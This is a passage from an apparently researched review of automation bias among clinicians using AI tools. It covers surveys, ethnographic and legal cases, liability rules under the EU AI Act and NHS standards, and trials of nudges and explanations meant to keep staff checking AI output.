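The radiologists' behaviour was probably less extreme than their answers. The 23 who thought the tool made them less likely to overlook a bleed must sometimes have acted on a mark they had not expected. The mark probably makes them look again, and if they then see the bleed, they trust what they see. That helps patients whose bleeding is obvious on a second look, but not those whose bleeding the radiologist still doubts.

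Some radiologists may also act on marks they don't believe. Only two trusted the tool when they disagreed with it, but 21 felt legally vulnerable if they overrode it, so at least 19 felt vulnerable rejecting advice they did not say they trusted. The tool's timing added to the worry. Its output sometimes arrived after the radiologist had dictated the report, when it could contradict the report but no longer help with the reading, and one respondent wrote that it could "frame" them.

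Specialists in brain imaging were more likely than the others to say that false alarms outweighed the benefit (52% compared with 24%), perhaps because they need less help to find a bleed. Del Gaizo and colleagues did not compare the answers with the tool's accuracy in this survey, so the results can't show whether the distrust was deserved.

### From scepticism to dependence

Khumalo and Alaqra interviewed 18 health professionals involved in cancer care and one AI developer, and heard much more favourable opinions. They recruited people already familiar with AI, through professional networks, institutional websites and referrals from earlier participants, so they probably missed staff who avoid the subject.

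Participants said that clinicians who are anxious about a tool at first can later become uneasy when it has *not* reviewed an examination. That unease may be reasonable if the tool finds cancers that people miss. It also resembles the heart-sound experiment, in which participants lost confidence in their own judgement while their unaided accuracy stayed steady. A department could therefore struggle to work without a tool well before anyone's skill has declined.

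Distrust did not always come from the tool's mistakes. In one case, radiologists resisted a tool because nobody had told them about it early on, and they continued to resent it even though other institutions had accepted it. Another participant thought that some older colleagues distrust AI, while some younger ones hesitate out of fear or a lack of confidence. A single training course is unlikely to suit both groups.

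Many participants accepted that clinicians are responsible for mistakes made using an AI tool. One said that an error is "always on the radiologist, not on the AI". But accepting responsibility does not make a radiologist better at finding errors. Some participants also complained that organisations left staff to work out for themselves which tools to use and how.

### Results that nobody questions

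An ethnographer spends time with people at work and can sometimes see when they do something different from what they say. *Redefining intelligence* (van Voorst, 2025) drew on fieldwork in two Dutch and two Estonian hospitals, where early participants introduced her to later ones.

In one Estonian laboratory, physicians and researchers used an AI system to look for patterns in blood samples that might explain rare diseases. They described themselves as its overseers and insisted that it should never work alone. But in the meeting that van Voorst attended and in conversations over coffee, they treated its results as facts to base a grant application or an article on. Nobody asked whether anyone had checked them. When van Voorst asked the head of the department whether the system ever made mistakes, the head laughed and answered, "That is impossible."

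The staff's main evidence was that nobody had ever caught the system making a mistake. But they had no way to catch one, because the system did work that no human had done before and none of them knew how it reached its results. They also seemed unaware that a pharmaceutical company had funded the programmer and asked for a system that would detect diseases for which the company had or was developing treatments. A disease might therefore have been missing from the results because the company had no treatment for it and was not developing one.

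van Voorst does not claim that the system was wrong, and she attended only one short meeting. The laboratory used the results for research, so a mistake would have wasted money and time before it reached a patient. A clinic that treated AI output in the same way would have no such delay.

The Dutch dermatologists she watched were more careful. They used a tool that estimated the risk of cancer from a photograph of a mole, and they knew from pilot studies that it often raised false alarms. Some argued aloud with the screen, and one told her that his work began when the estimate was very high, because he then had to find out whether the system had "gone haywire".

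van Voorst presents this as a skill, a sense of when not to follow the machine. She did not measure whether the doctors overruled it in the right cases, and they could not explain how they chose. The checking she describes was also mostly of alarms. When the tool gave a harmless-looking mole a low score, the dermatologist pointed to the number as confirmation. Doctors who have learned to expect false alarms are not necessarily prepared for false reassurance.

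### Egyptian nurses and missed care

A nurse who trusts an alert system may stop checking on patients it hasn't flagged, or may have no time for them because she is answering false alarms. Either could increase missed care, meaning tasks that nurses omit, delay or only partly complete. Alanazi and colleagues surveyed nurses about AI and missed care but did not find that AI increased or reduced missed care.

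The researchers recruited a convenience sample, meaning nurses who were easy to reach, in six hospitals in one Egyptian governorate. Only nurses who had used an AI-related tool could take part, so there were no non-users for comparison. The researchers also had no logs of how often each nurse used the tools. They mainly tested whether nurses who rely more on intuition miss more care. These nurses reported slightly less missed care, but the association was not statistically significant after adjustment for experience, education and other factors.

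The nurses without AI training also did not report more missed care. Their adjusted scores were about 12 points lower (the average score was 81), though the difference could be due to chance. A summary table in the same paper shows the opposite result and marks it as significant, but the table conflicts with both the full analysis and the text, so it is not good evidence that training helps.

Fourteen of 20 invited nurses also gave interviews. Most thought AI-related tools helped them notice problems and saved time for patients. Ten raised ethical concerns or worries about trust and dependence, and one said, "I rely more on my experience because I don't understand the machines well." The interviews help describe how nurses see the tools, but finding out whether the tools changed how much care patients received would require a comparison over time, with records of use and staffing.

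### Who can overrule the software

A nurse can understand a tool, notice its mistake and still be unable to correct it. National Nurses United, a US union, gathered responses from more than 2,300 nurses and members in early 2024. According to Advisory Board (2024), half said their employers used algorithms to judge how ill patients were and how much nursing they needed. Of these, 69% said the results differed from their own assessments. The union's *Risky Business* adds that 29% could not override the software when they disagreed.

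The survey did not establish whether the nurses or the scores were right, and a union that campaigns on AI is likely to hear from nurses who share its concerns. But the nurses attributed the mismatch to late record entries, because the software depends on what they have entered and they are often too busy to update the record immediately. If a hospital also sets staffing by these scores, a shortage of nurses could sustain itself. Late entries would make patients look less ill, so the hospital would assign fewer nurses, who would then fall further behind.

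In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report the AI Now Institute published in November, Wells and Park (2026) argue that AI tools are reorganising nursing at the expense of workers and patients. They write that employers often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for an error. The institute does advocacy as well as research, and calls its work "action-oriented" in *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*.

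The evidence came from eight focus groups with 16 nurses in six states and a workshop of about 60, according to 格隆汇's Chinese news summary, *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026). All participants belonged to National Nurses United, which Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* portrays as more hostile to AI than other unions. Wells and Park acknowledge the sample is too small to show how common these experiences are.

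Their report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose night shift combines the experiences of real nurses. She is working that night only because she couldn't find anyone with the power to override the scheduling software. A remote nurse calls her away from one patient to another who might fall. She spends much of the shift at a screen correcting AI summaries and orders. An elderly man who cannot follow an on-screen "AI nurse" throws a shoe at it. Her story illustrates how checking a tool can take a nurse away from patients, but a composite character cannot show how often this happens.

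Nurses have made a similar complaint about a real scheduling system, Timpani, which the hospital chain HCA developed with the software company Palantir and uses at about 130 sites. *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by Wired, includes an account from a critical-care nurse in Florida who described working shifts with four colleagues, every one of them junior. Because she had to help them with milder cases, she said, the most seriously ill patients waited longer for care. If her account is right, software that plays no part in clinical decisions can still harm patients by leaving a ward without enough staff who know what to look for.

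HCA replied that nursing leaders make the final scheduling decisions, while the nurse complained that the company was "letting AI dictate". Both could be right. A manager may have permission to change the schedule but no time to build a better one, or may be at home when the night staff discover the problem. HCA could help settle this by publishing how often managers change the software's schedules and how long a nurse's appeal takes. The company also told reporters that Timpani had saved nursing managers a great deal of time, and that the opinions of 16 union members could not measure its performance. But nurses told Wired that they now spend more time swapping shifts and appealing schedules, so some of the work may have moved from managers to nurses.

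Rank can matter as much as software settings. Value the Markets' *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, a repost of an Associated Press story, describes a nurse who raised a concern and was told to follow the protocol, before a physician intervened. The nurse knew enough to object but needed someone more senior for the objection to be taken seriously.

Employers give a different picture. In a University of California article, a representative of one of its hospitals says, "We don't make top-down decisions when it comes to nursing practices." The article praises an AI model that helps emergency staff rule out patients who are not at serious risk of sepsis, so that nurses can concentrate on the others. This is a benefit if the model is accurate, but it also makes omission errors possible, because a patient the model wrongly rules out no longer gets the repeated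 checks that every patient once received.

### Monitoring at home, fall alerts and social work

None of the 12 items Miller and Mutha selected is mainly about care homes or social work, where staff may have no doctor nearby to ask about a doubtful result.

An older study of home care gives some reason for optimism. Van Voorst describes research that the anthropologist Jeannette Pols published in 2010 on Dutch nurses who monitored chronically ill people remotely. The nurses had feared that the technology would lead to neglect, because a webcam could not show them a week of unwashed dishes or let them smell that a patient had stopped washing. Knowing what they could no longer notice, they looked harder at the data and contacted patients more often. But the equipment did not use AI to decide who needed attention. A nurse who receives only the cases a program has selected has less chance to suspect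 a problem in the rest.

Fall sensors in a care home do make such a selection. In an invented example, two care workers look after 40 residents at night. The sensors produce 30 alerts a night, and a resident falls once every five nights, so the workers answer about 150 alerts for each fall. Each alert takes four minutes, which adds up to two hours a night. The workers may reasonably begin to finish what they are doing for one resident before answering the next alert, which delays help when someone has fallen.

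The opposite danger arises if the home has cut its hourly rounds because it has sensors. A resident who falls without triggering a sensor may then lie on the floor until morning. A survey question about whether these workers trust the sensors would not reveal either problem. Researchers would learn more by asking them how long they take to answer an alert and when they last checked on a resident without being alerted.

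AI transcription creates another checking problem in social work. Suppose a child tells a social worker, "I don't like it when Dad's friend stays", and the draft record reads, "I don't like it when Dad stays." Because the sentence is fluent, a social worker who has made four visits that day may not remember that the child said "friend". A manager who reads the file later did not hear the child, and the record could influence whether the child keeps seeing the father. If asked whether she checks her drafts, the social worker would probably say yes, truthfully, because she did read this one, but only a recording or the family could reveal the mistake.

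### Why staff cannot report their own automation bias

Only four of the 65 teleradiologists admitted to looking less thoroughly after a negative AI result. In the NHS mammogram experiment, readers using the software found only about half as many of the cancers it had missed as they did when reading alone. The teleradiologists used a different tool, which many of them disliked, so perhaps few of them did rely on it. But the mammogram readers, if asked, might also have sincerely said that they looked just as thoroughly.

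People remember overruling a tool because they had to make a decision, but they are much less likely to notice when they failed to look again. To know that a tool had misled them, someone reading a scan would have to learn that the patient had cancer after all, which rarhappens, and know what they would have seen without the tool, which is never possible. Stated attitudes are a poor guide to over-reliance, since older mammography research found signs of automation bias even among readers who said they mistrusted the software.

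Staff seem to notice over-reliance more easily in others than in themselves. A few of the participants in cancer care had noticed automation bias in their colleagues. One had seen reviewers "just buy the AI's decision", and another thought younger professionals were more susceptible. Suppose all 20 radiologists in a department believed that some of their colleagues relied too heavily on a tool but that they themselves did not. At least one would be wrong about herself, unless nobody relied on it too heavily and all 20 were wrong about their colleagues. Reports about colleagues may be more accurate than self-reports, but they can also exaggerate how common over-reliance is, because several people may remember the same striking incident.

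Embarrassment also discourages staff from admitting that they skipped a check, since doing so is close to admitting negligence. The Egyptian nurses gave recorded interviews in the hospitals where they worked, which may have made such admissions harder. Staff can more easily report facts that do not reflect on their diligence, such as how long their training lasted, whether a result arrived before they signed the report, and whether they had the power to change it.

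Anonymity makes it easier for staff to be candid but limits what researchers can learn from the answers. Four of the 65 radiologists in Del Gaizo and colleagues' survey admitted to looking less thoroughly. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not match answers to the scans each radiologist had read, so they could not check whether these four missed more of the bleeds that the tool had failed to mark than the other 61 did.

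## Incidents, legal claims and duties of oversight

An incident report or a lawsuit can reveal over-reliance that staff did not notice in themselves. These records describe real injuries, which experiments cannot, but they cover only mistakes that someone noticed and thought worth pursuing.

### Faults in the device and mistakes in its use

In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their medical devices. *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 reports from 2015 to October 2021 about devices that use machine learning. It classed 93% as problems with the device and 7% as problems with how people used it. The data going into the device, rather than the algorithm, was the largest contributor, in 82% of the reports.

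Patients were harmed in 16% of the events in the database. Problems with how a device was used were about four times as likely to involve harm as problems with the device itself (relative risk 4.2, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). These figures imply that roughly 10 of the 19 use problems and about 32 of the 247 device problems harmed a patient, so device problems still accounted for about three-quarters of the harmful events.

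The fourfold difference may partly reflect which problems get reported. Operators complain to the manufacturer when a scanner produces unusable images, even if no patient is harmed. But a radiologist who accepts a wrong "normal" result sees no problem to report, so the manufacturer is unlikely to hear of it unless the patient is injured. This would make use problems look rarer and more harmful than they are. The reports also predate the spread of LLMs in clinics.

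*Research on intellectual property rights and legal liability definition* covers 17 legal disputes over AI in children's medicine, and attributes seven to defects in the algorithm and seven to improper use by hospitals or physicians. Its figures should be treated with caution, because it describes all 17 as misdiagnoses in one place and only 12 in another. But lawsuits would be expected to show a more even split than manufacturers' reports, since those reports are about the device and patients who sue usually start with the doctor.

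### A dislocated shoulder that three doctors missed

*A European artificial intelligence sovereignty agenda for healthcare* (Felländer-Tsai, Loutfi and colleagues, 2026) describes an elderly patient who fell and hurt their left shoulder. An AI tool identified a fracture of the upper arm bone with the pieces still in place. The radiologist confirmed the fracture, and the report did not mention a dislocation. In the emergency department, a physician who admitted having little experience with X-rays trusted the report. The orthopaedic surgeon on duty heard about the fracture but did not see the images, and recommended a check in two weeks.

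New X-rays at that check showed that the shoulder was dislocated. When doctors looked again at the first X-rays, they saw that it had been dislocated from the start. The patient had a complete tear of the rotator cuff, the group of tendons that steadies the shoulder, and could barely move the joint.

The second look at the X-rays showed that the radiologist missed a visible dislocation, but not that the AI caused the miss. Felländer-Tsai and colleagues suggest that the tool's finding anchored everyone's later judgement. This is plausible, but radiologists overlooked second injuries after finding a first one long before they had AI. The fall may also have torn the tendons, so the delay may not account for all the damage. The case report is a clinical team's account in a journal, and no court or official investigator has tested it.

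Three doctors handled the case after the AI tool, but only the radiologist had both the images and the skill to read them, since the emergency physician lacked the skill and the surgeon did not have the images. An incident form that listed the cause as "over-reliance on AI" would omit the last two failures, which could have happened with any mistaken radiology report.

The case might not count as a device problem. If the manufacturer sold the tool only to find fractures, the tool worked as intended. Its users needed to know that a mark on a fracture was no evidence about the joint beside it.

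### Why missed cases seldom become incident reports

When a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because of a mistaken alert, there is a record of what she did, when and where. An omission error leaves only a "normal" result, and the later harm looks like the natural course of a disease. In the shoulder case, the mistake was discovered after two weeks because the patient already had an appointment for another X-ray.

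A report that mentions AI depends on several people doing things that their jobs may not require. Suppose that an AI tool and the staff who check its output both miss disease in 100 patients. Half of these patients later receive the right diagnosis at the same hospital. For one in five of that half, a doctor goes back to the old scan and sees the disease. In half of those cases, the record shows that AI had analysed the scan. The hospital can then file at most five reports that mention AI, and a manager who receives five cannot tell whether five patients were missed or 100. These proportions are invented, but each step can only reduce the count.

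Staff also have to feel able to report what they find. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, a study of Romanian health professionals, treats this as a question of clinicians' behaviour as well as technology, namely whether they trust a system, feel able to challenge it, and know how to communicate and report an error.

British healthcare organisations have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to be open with patients after harm. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* points out that clinicians must also be able to explain and justify their decisions, which is difficult if nobody can follow how the software reached its result. After an omission error, a hospital may not yet have connected the injury to its own mistake, so it cannot be open with the patient about it.

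### The first negligence claims in England

In September 2026, Daniel Sokol, a barrister and medical ethicist, wrote that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor in a patient's care. According to Sánchez's summary of the article, Sokol also wrote that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, had received referrals about doctors misusing AI.

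NHS Resolution's *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* neither confirms nor contradicts Sokol's account. It calls AI "still relatively novel from a claims perspective" and asks organisations to report potential claims early. On 10 September, Edmunds (2026) welcomed the commission's work in *NHS Resolution supports publication of national AI Commission report* and also announced no claims. Sokol's account therefore rests on an opinion article, though a lawyer in the field wrote it. Even if the account is correct, a claim is only an allegation, and "possible factor" leaves open whether the AI was wrong, whether a clinician followed it and whether the patient would have been harmed anyway.

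*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) mentions a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The ruling concerned who had agreed to make the decision, and did not in itself establish that a doctor had failed to check the result or had been able to check it.

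NHS Resolution expects patients to sue the NHS organisation that treated them far more often than they sue the AI developer. This is even more likely after a missed diagnosis, because the harm can take years to show and product liability law may not cover delayed harm. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors in legal cases, warns that clinicians risk bearing all the legal responsibility for a defective AI system because the law does not clearly define such systems as "products" (New Law Journal, *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*).

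NHS employees who are held responsible for an AI error rarely have to pay the damages themselves. NHS Resolution's schemes cover negligence in NHS care even when staff use AI outside approved processes, though they do not pay for a defence against criminal charges of gross negligence. A doctor can still face a professional investigation and the distress of being the subject of a claim.

### Liable for following and for refusing

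Clinicians may be liable for misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong AI recommendation, or for disregarding available information if they reject a correct one. Sánchez attributes this dilemma to the uneven adoption of medical AI, because using it is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent.

English law eases this bind because a doctor can be wrong about a patient without being negligent. Under the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what she did. A later case, Bolitho, added that the opinion must stand up to logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's commentary on an expert statement published in July, concludes that Bolam still applies when clinicians use AI. But NHS Resolution notes that no relevant case has yet clarified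 the standard of care for AI tools, so doctors have no ruling to consult on what a responsible colleague would do with a doubtful AI result.

The standard may also change. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* describes an emerging argument that physicians could be negligent if they do not use a highly accurate tool that would have prevented an error. It warns that this could pressure them to defer to the tool against their own judgement. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that even when a tool is more accurate on average, doctors should have to rely on it only if their institution has endorsed it and they know enough about it to judge when it applies. This would protect a doctor who ignored an AI product that her hospital had never tested, but it would make the hospital's testing more important.

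Experiments with mock jurors suggest that radiologists face more legal risk when they wrongly reject an AI finding than when they and the AI make the same mistake. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, in which participants judged imaginary lawsuits against radiologists. In one, the radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of participants sided against the radiologist in the first case and 78.7% in the second. In both cases, fewer did so when the AI had also found nothing wrong.

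Many participants would have found against the radiologist whatever the AI did, so disagreeing with the AI accounts for only part of these percentages. The comparison is still revealing, because a radiologist who misses a bleed fails the patient just as badly whether or not the AI misses it too. The AI's flags were also all correct in the cases participants saw. If one flag in 12 is correct, as in the earlier screening example, a radiologist who dismisses 12 flags is right about 11 of them, but only the remaining patient has a reason to sue.

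Participants were more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. This gives hospitals a reason to measure a tool's false alarm rate among their own patients. Bettelheim reports that Bernstein's team also found that double-checking AI results could reduce doctors' legal risk, if they have time to do it.

Johns Hopkins researchers writing in *JAMA Health Forum*, whom Bettelheim quotes, noted that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that had adopted the technology. They argued that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people see the operator as in control.

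### How fear of blame becomes deference

A radiologist who is almost sure that an AI mark on a brain scan is a false alarm still has a good legal reason to order another scan, even if she thinks the patient does not need it. If the second scan is clear, the patient has lost an afternoon and the hospital has paid for the scan, but nobody is likely to sue her. If she dismisses the mark and is wrong, the record will show that the AI had marked the bleed and she overruled it. The two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment who felt obliged to follow up doubtful marks were responding to this difference in legal risk. The 21 of 65 teleradiologists who felt legally vulnerable if they overrode their tool may have been responding to it too.

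The pressure is weaker when the AI has marked nothing. A radiologist with a slight suspicion can order a scan without much legal risk. But if she doesn't, the AI's "normal" result will support her later, and jurors may be more forgiving. Fear of blame should therefore lead mainly to commission errors, such as unnecessary tests, and do little to prevent omissions. Bernstein worries about such "defensive medicine", but Sánchez classes the idea that AI increases it as an untested hypothesis. Testing it would require comparing how often doctors order tests for patients with similar findings before and after a tool is introduced.

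In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, called for laws to shield physicians from liability when AI products injure patients despite the physicians using them as intended. Bettelheim reports that the association would hold hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible when they require staff to use a product that leads to a harmful error. A radiologist with this protection could dismiss a false alarm with less fear of liability, but she might also have less reason to check a "normal" result. If using a tool "as intended" includes checking its output, a court would still have to decide whether she had really checked.

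Health care providers are still the liable party in most US states, according to Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that he told a *Newsweek* conference that hospitals and leading AI companies are in "a standoff" over who will control and take responsibility for AI agents, which act with less supervision. Utah is considering shared liability, and a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there has bought malpractice insurance. Insurers that may have to pay for a company's mistakes have a reason to ask how often its product makes them, and few hospitals can find that out alone.

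### Who must train staff and arrange oversight

The EU's AI Act sets the most explicit duties, but the main ones do not yet apply to most medical devices. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* explains that medical AI can count as high-risk if it is a regulated device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess. An AI scribe that falls outside device regulation would usually not count as high-risk.

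Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to monitor them and to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

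In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties. Sánchez gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, 16 months later than first planned, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, one year later than first planned.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers AI literacy and is not limited to high-risk systems. The original wording took effect in February 2025 and required developers and organisations using AI to take measures to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The European Commission later proposed replacing this with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage such measures. Hospitals should rely on the consolidated text of the amended Act for the current wording, as Sánchez also advises them to do for the dates.

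| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 4 (original wording) | Developers and users of AI | Measures to ensure staff have enough AI literacy |
| EU AI Act, article 14 | Developers of high-risk systems | A design that people can understand, override and stop |
| EU AI Act, article 26 | Organisations using high-risk systems | Competent, trained and supported people to oversee them |
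| US exemption for decision support | Developers who want the exemption | Software whose basis a professional can review |
| NHS standard DCB0129 | Manufacturers of health software | A documented assessment of risks to patients |
| NHS standard DCB0160 | Organisations that put it into use | The same for the software in their own service |

The US exemption sets conditions for the product but does not require hospitals to train anyone. It does not cover software that analyses medical images, so mammography and fracture tools remain devices. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance for other advisory software, saying it did not intend to enforce device rules for some products that give a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The 2022 version was stricter about single recommendations, partly because people are more likely to over-rely on one specific answer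 than on a list. Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering a new framework for AI-enabled devices, and that the device makers' trade group opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

In England, the two NHS standards require a registered clinician, acting as clinical safety officer, to oversee a hazard log and a written case that the remaining risks are acceptable. For a heart-sound tool, one hazard would be that a doctor accepts a false "normal". As controls, the manufacturer might list a warning about the patients in its training data, and the clinic might list staff training and a second examination. NHS Resolution tells organisations to train staff in a tool's limitations as well as its use, watch for drift in its performance, and record which version was running at any time. Clyde & Co note that NHS trusts cannot pass their duty of care to a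 supplier.

These duties may become clearer. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) reports that the government will accept all 44 of the National Commission's recommendations. Acceptance does not itself change the law, and hospitals will need to see the contracts and rules that follow.

### A human check without time or skill

In the earlier screening example, a tool clears 8,920 patients, and rereading their scans at two minutes each takes about 297 hours. Suppose a hospital gives one doctor 50 hours to review and sign all of them. She has about 20 seconds for each scan, including the time to open it, which is a sixth of the time needed to reread it. The hospital can still show an auditor 8,920 signatures as evidence that a human checked every patient's scan.

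Sánchez observes that staff can satisfy a requirement for a "human in the loop" by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. How far this would be legally acceptable depends on which rule applies. The US exemption depends on whether the software lets a professional review the basis of its advice, so a developer could meet it even if no customer gave staff enough time to do so. An NHS safety case could list the doctor's review as a control and appear complete, but the clinical safety officer would have no good reason to rely on that review.

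Article 26 of the EU's AI Act would be harder to satisfy. It does not mention time, but 20 seconds a scan is difficult to describe as "necessary support". A trainee who had never learned to read such scans would not meet the competence requirement, however much time she had. The article does not yet apply to most medical devices, so it is unclear whether regulators will interpret it this way.

Negligence is judged by the care a patient received, and a hospital gains little protection by assigning the check to a beginner. English courts expect a junior doctor to meet the standard of the post she is filling, so inexperience is no defence. If a junior doctor with 20 seconds for each check misses an obvious tumour, the patient may win the claim. The hospital's insurer would pay, but the doctor's name would be on the report, and her regulator might ask why she signed it. Her best evidence would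 be an earlier written warning that the schedule left no time to look.

Better records could help show whether staff checked an AI output or only signed it off. NHS Resolution recommends documenting how staff considered the output and any reasons for following or overriding it. Asking for reasons in both cases avoids the problem Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues saw in rules that create extra work only for staff who disagree with the AI. But a doctor with 20 seconds per scan can't write a reason for each one, and will probably paste the same sentence for all 8,920. A hospital could detect this by comparing the time she spent on each image with the time a careful reading takes. It would then have to decide whether to pay for more hours or stop counting her signature as a check.

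## Trials of ways to keep staff checking

A hospital can try to keep staff checking the AI's output by changing what the screen shows, when staff see it, what they know or what managers measure. Researchers have tested some of these remedies, mostly on written cases, but others are still proposals.

| Remedy | Main cause it addresses | Evidence | Cost in staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reminder and traffic light | Over-trust | Randomised trial with written cases | Seconds per case, plus extra checks |
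| Explanations | Lack of competence | Randomised trials with written cases and images | About half a minute per case for a long text |
| Judgement before advice | Over-trust | Experiments; part of some screening trials | A full unaided reading |
| Training | Lack of competence | Pilots and before-and-after tests | Up to 20 hours per person |
| Planted errors | Over-trust | Proposal | A few extra cases, plus debriefing |
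| Practice without AI | Lost skill, and so lost oversight | Proposal | About an hour for 30 old scans |
| Audit of cleared cases | Lost oversight | Some services do it; effect on staff unknown | Depends on the method |
| Tracking overrides | Distrust and over-trust | Easy to count, hard to interpret | Almost none to count |

### A traffic light for AI advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, published in June 2026, 72 doctors trained in AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, but the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of them. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw a two-part nudge consisting of a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a numeric rating with a coloured light for each recommendation.

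The rating was the average confidence of three LLMs, which were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 according to the trial's registration. A red light meant their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy. Orange meant it was higher but below 100%, and green meant it was 100%.

Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If it helped only in the three cases with errors, it raised scores in those cases by about 15 points. In the same team's earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points, so the nudge may have undone about half of that drop, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. Everyone in the nudge group saw both the reminder and the light, so either might have worked alone.

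The trial had no group that saw deliberately wrong ratings. The light would probably be wrong more often in a clinic. Qazi and colleagues planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating advice that contradicted what it would normally have written. A model is less likely to give its own mistake a low rating, and the other two models may make the same mistake. Averaging can also hide one model's low confidence. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%, and two models are 97% confident in a wrong diagnosis while the third is only 65% confident. The average is 86%, so the light is orange.

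Wrong ratings could lead staff to miss more AI errors than they would with no ratings. In an invented example, doctors catch 60% of wrong recommendations without a warning light. With the light, they catch 90% of the errors it marks red but only 20% of the rest, because they relax when it isn't red. If the light marks eight of ten errors red, doctors catch 7.6 on average, compared with six without it. If it marks only four, they catch 4.8. The light has to mark about 57% of errors red for doctors to catch as many as they would without it. A hospital should therefore test the light on mistakes its own tool has made.

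### Explanations that do not expose the mistake

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) used an older kind of image model to test whether explanations help staff to see when a tool is using the wrong evidence. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw them without.

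Unaided accuracy was 73%. The ordinary model raised it to 75.9% without explanations and 77.4% with them. A deliberately biased model lowered it to 61.7%, and explanations recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost, a gain that could be due to chance.

The explanations showed that the biased model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But to spot the bias, a clinician has to realise that a highlighted area is irrelevant, and AuntMinnieEurope reports that two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

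Later results for image explanations are no more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the image areas behind each prediction raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant.

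Written reasoning gave better results in the radiologist experiment described earlier, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, and those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The paper concludes that such reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

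The detailed results do not support that conclusion well. When the model was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time with the answer alone. The benefit probably came mostly from correct advice, which radiologists may have accepted more readily when they could follow the reasoning. When the model listed five possible diagnoses and its first choice was wrong, they gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. By contrast, in its 2022 guidance, the FDA had assumed that people over-rely more on a single answer than on a list. But the model was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, and not always the same ones, so a few persuasive mistakes could explain the difference.

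The step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the bare ones. At 240 words a minute, reading the longer answers takes about half a minute more per case, or about 50 minutes more over 100 cases.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If a clinician records a judgement before the AI's answer appears, the AI cannot have influenced it. But committing first can make people stick to a wrong answer, as the earlier experiments with dermatologists and with GPT-4 suggested.

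*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* compared three ways of delaying advice on a task outside medicine. Participants could ask for advice, ask for a similarity rating, or receive advice only when their decision disagreed with the AI's. None significantly improved overall performance. People who asked for advice were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Those who did not ask avoided some of the AI's mistakes but missed some of its correct answers.

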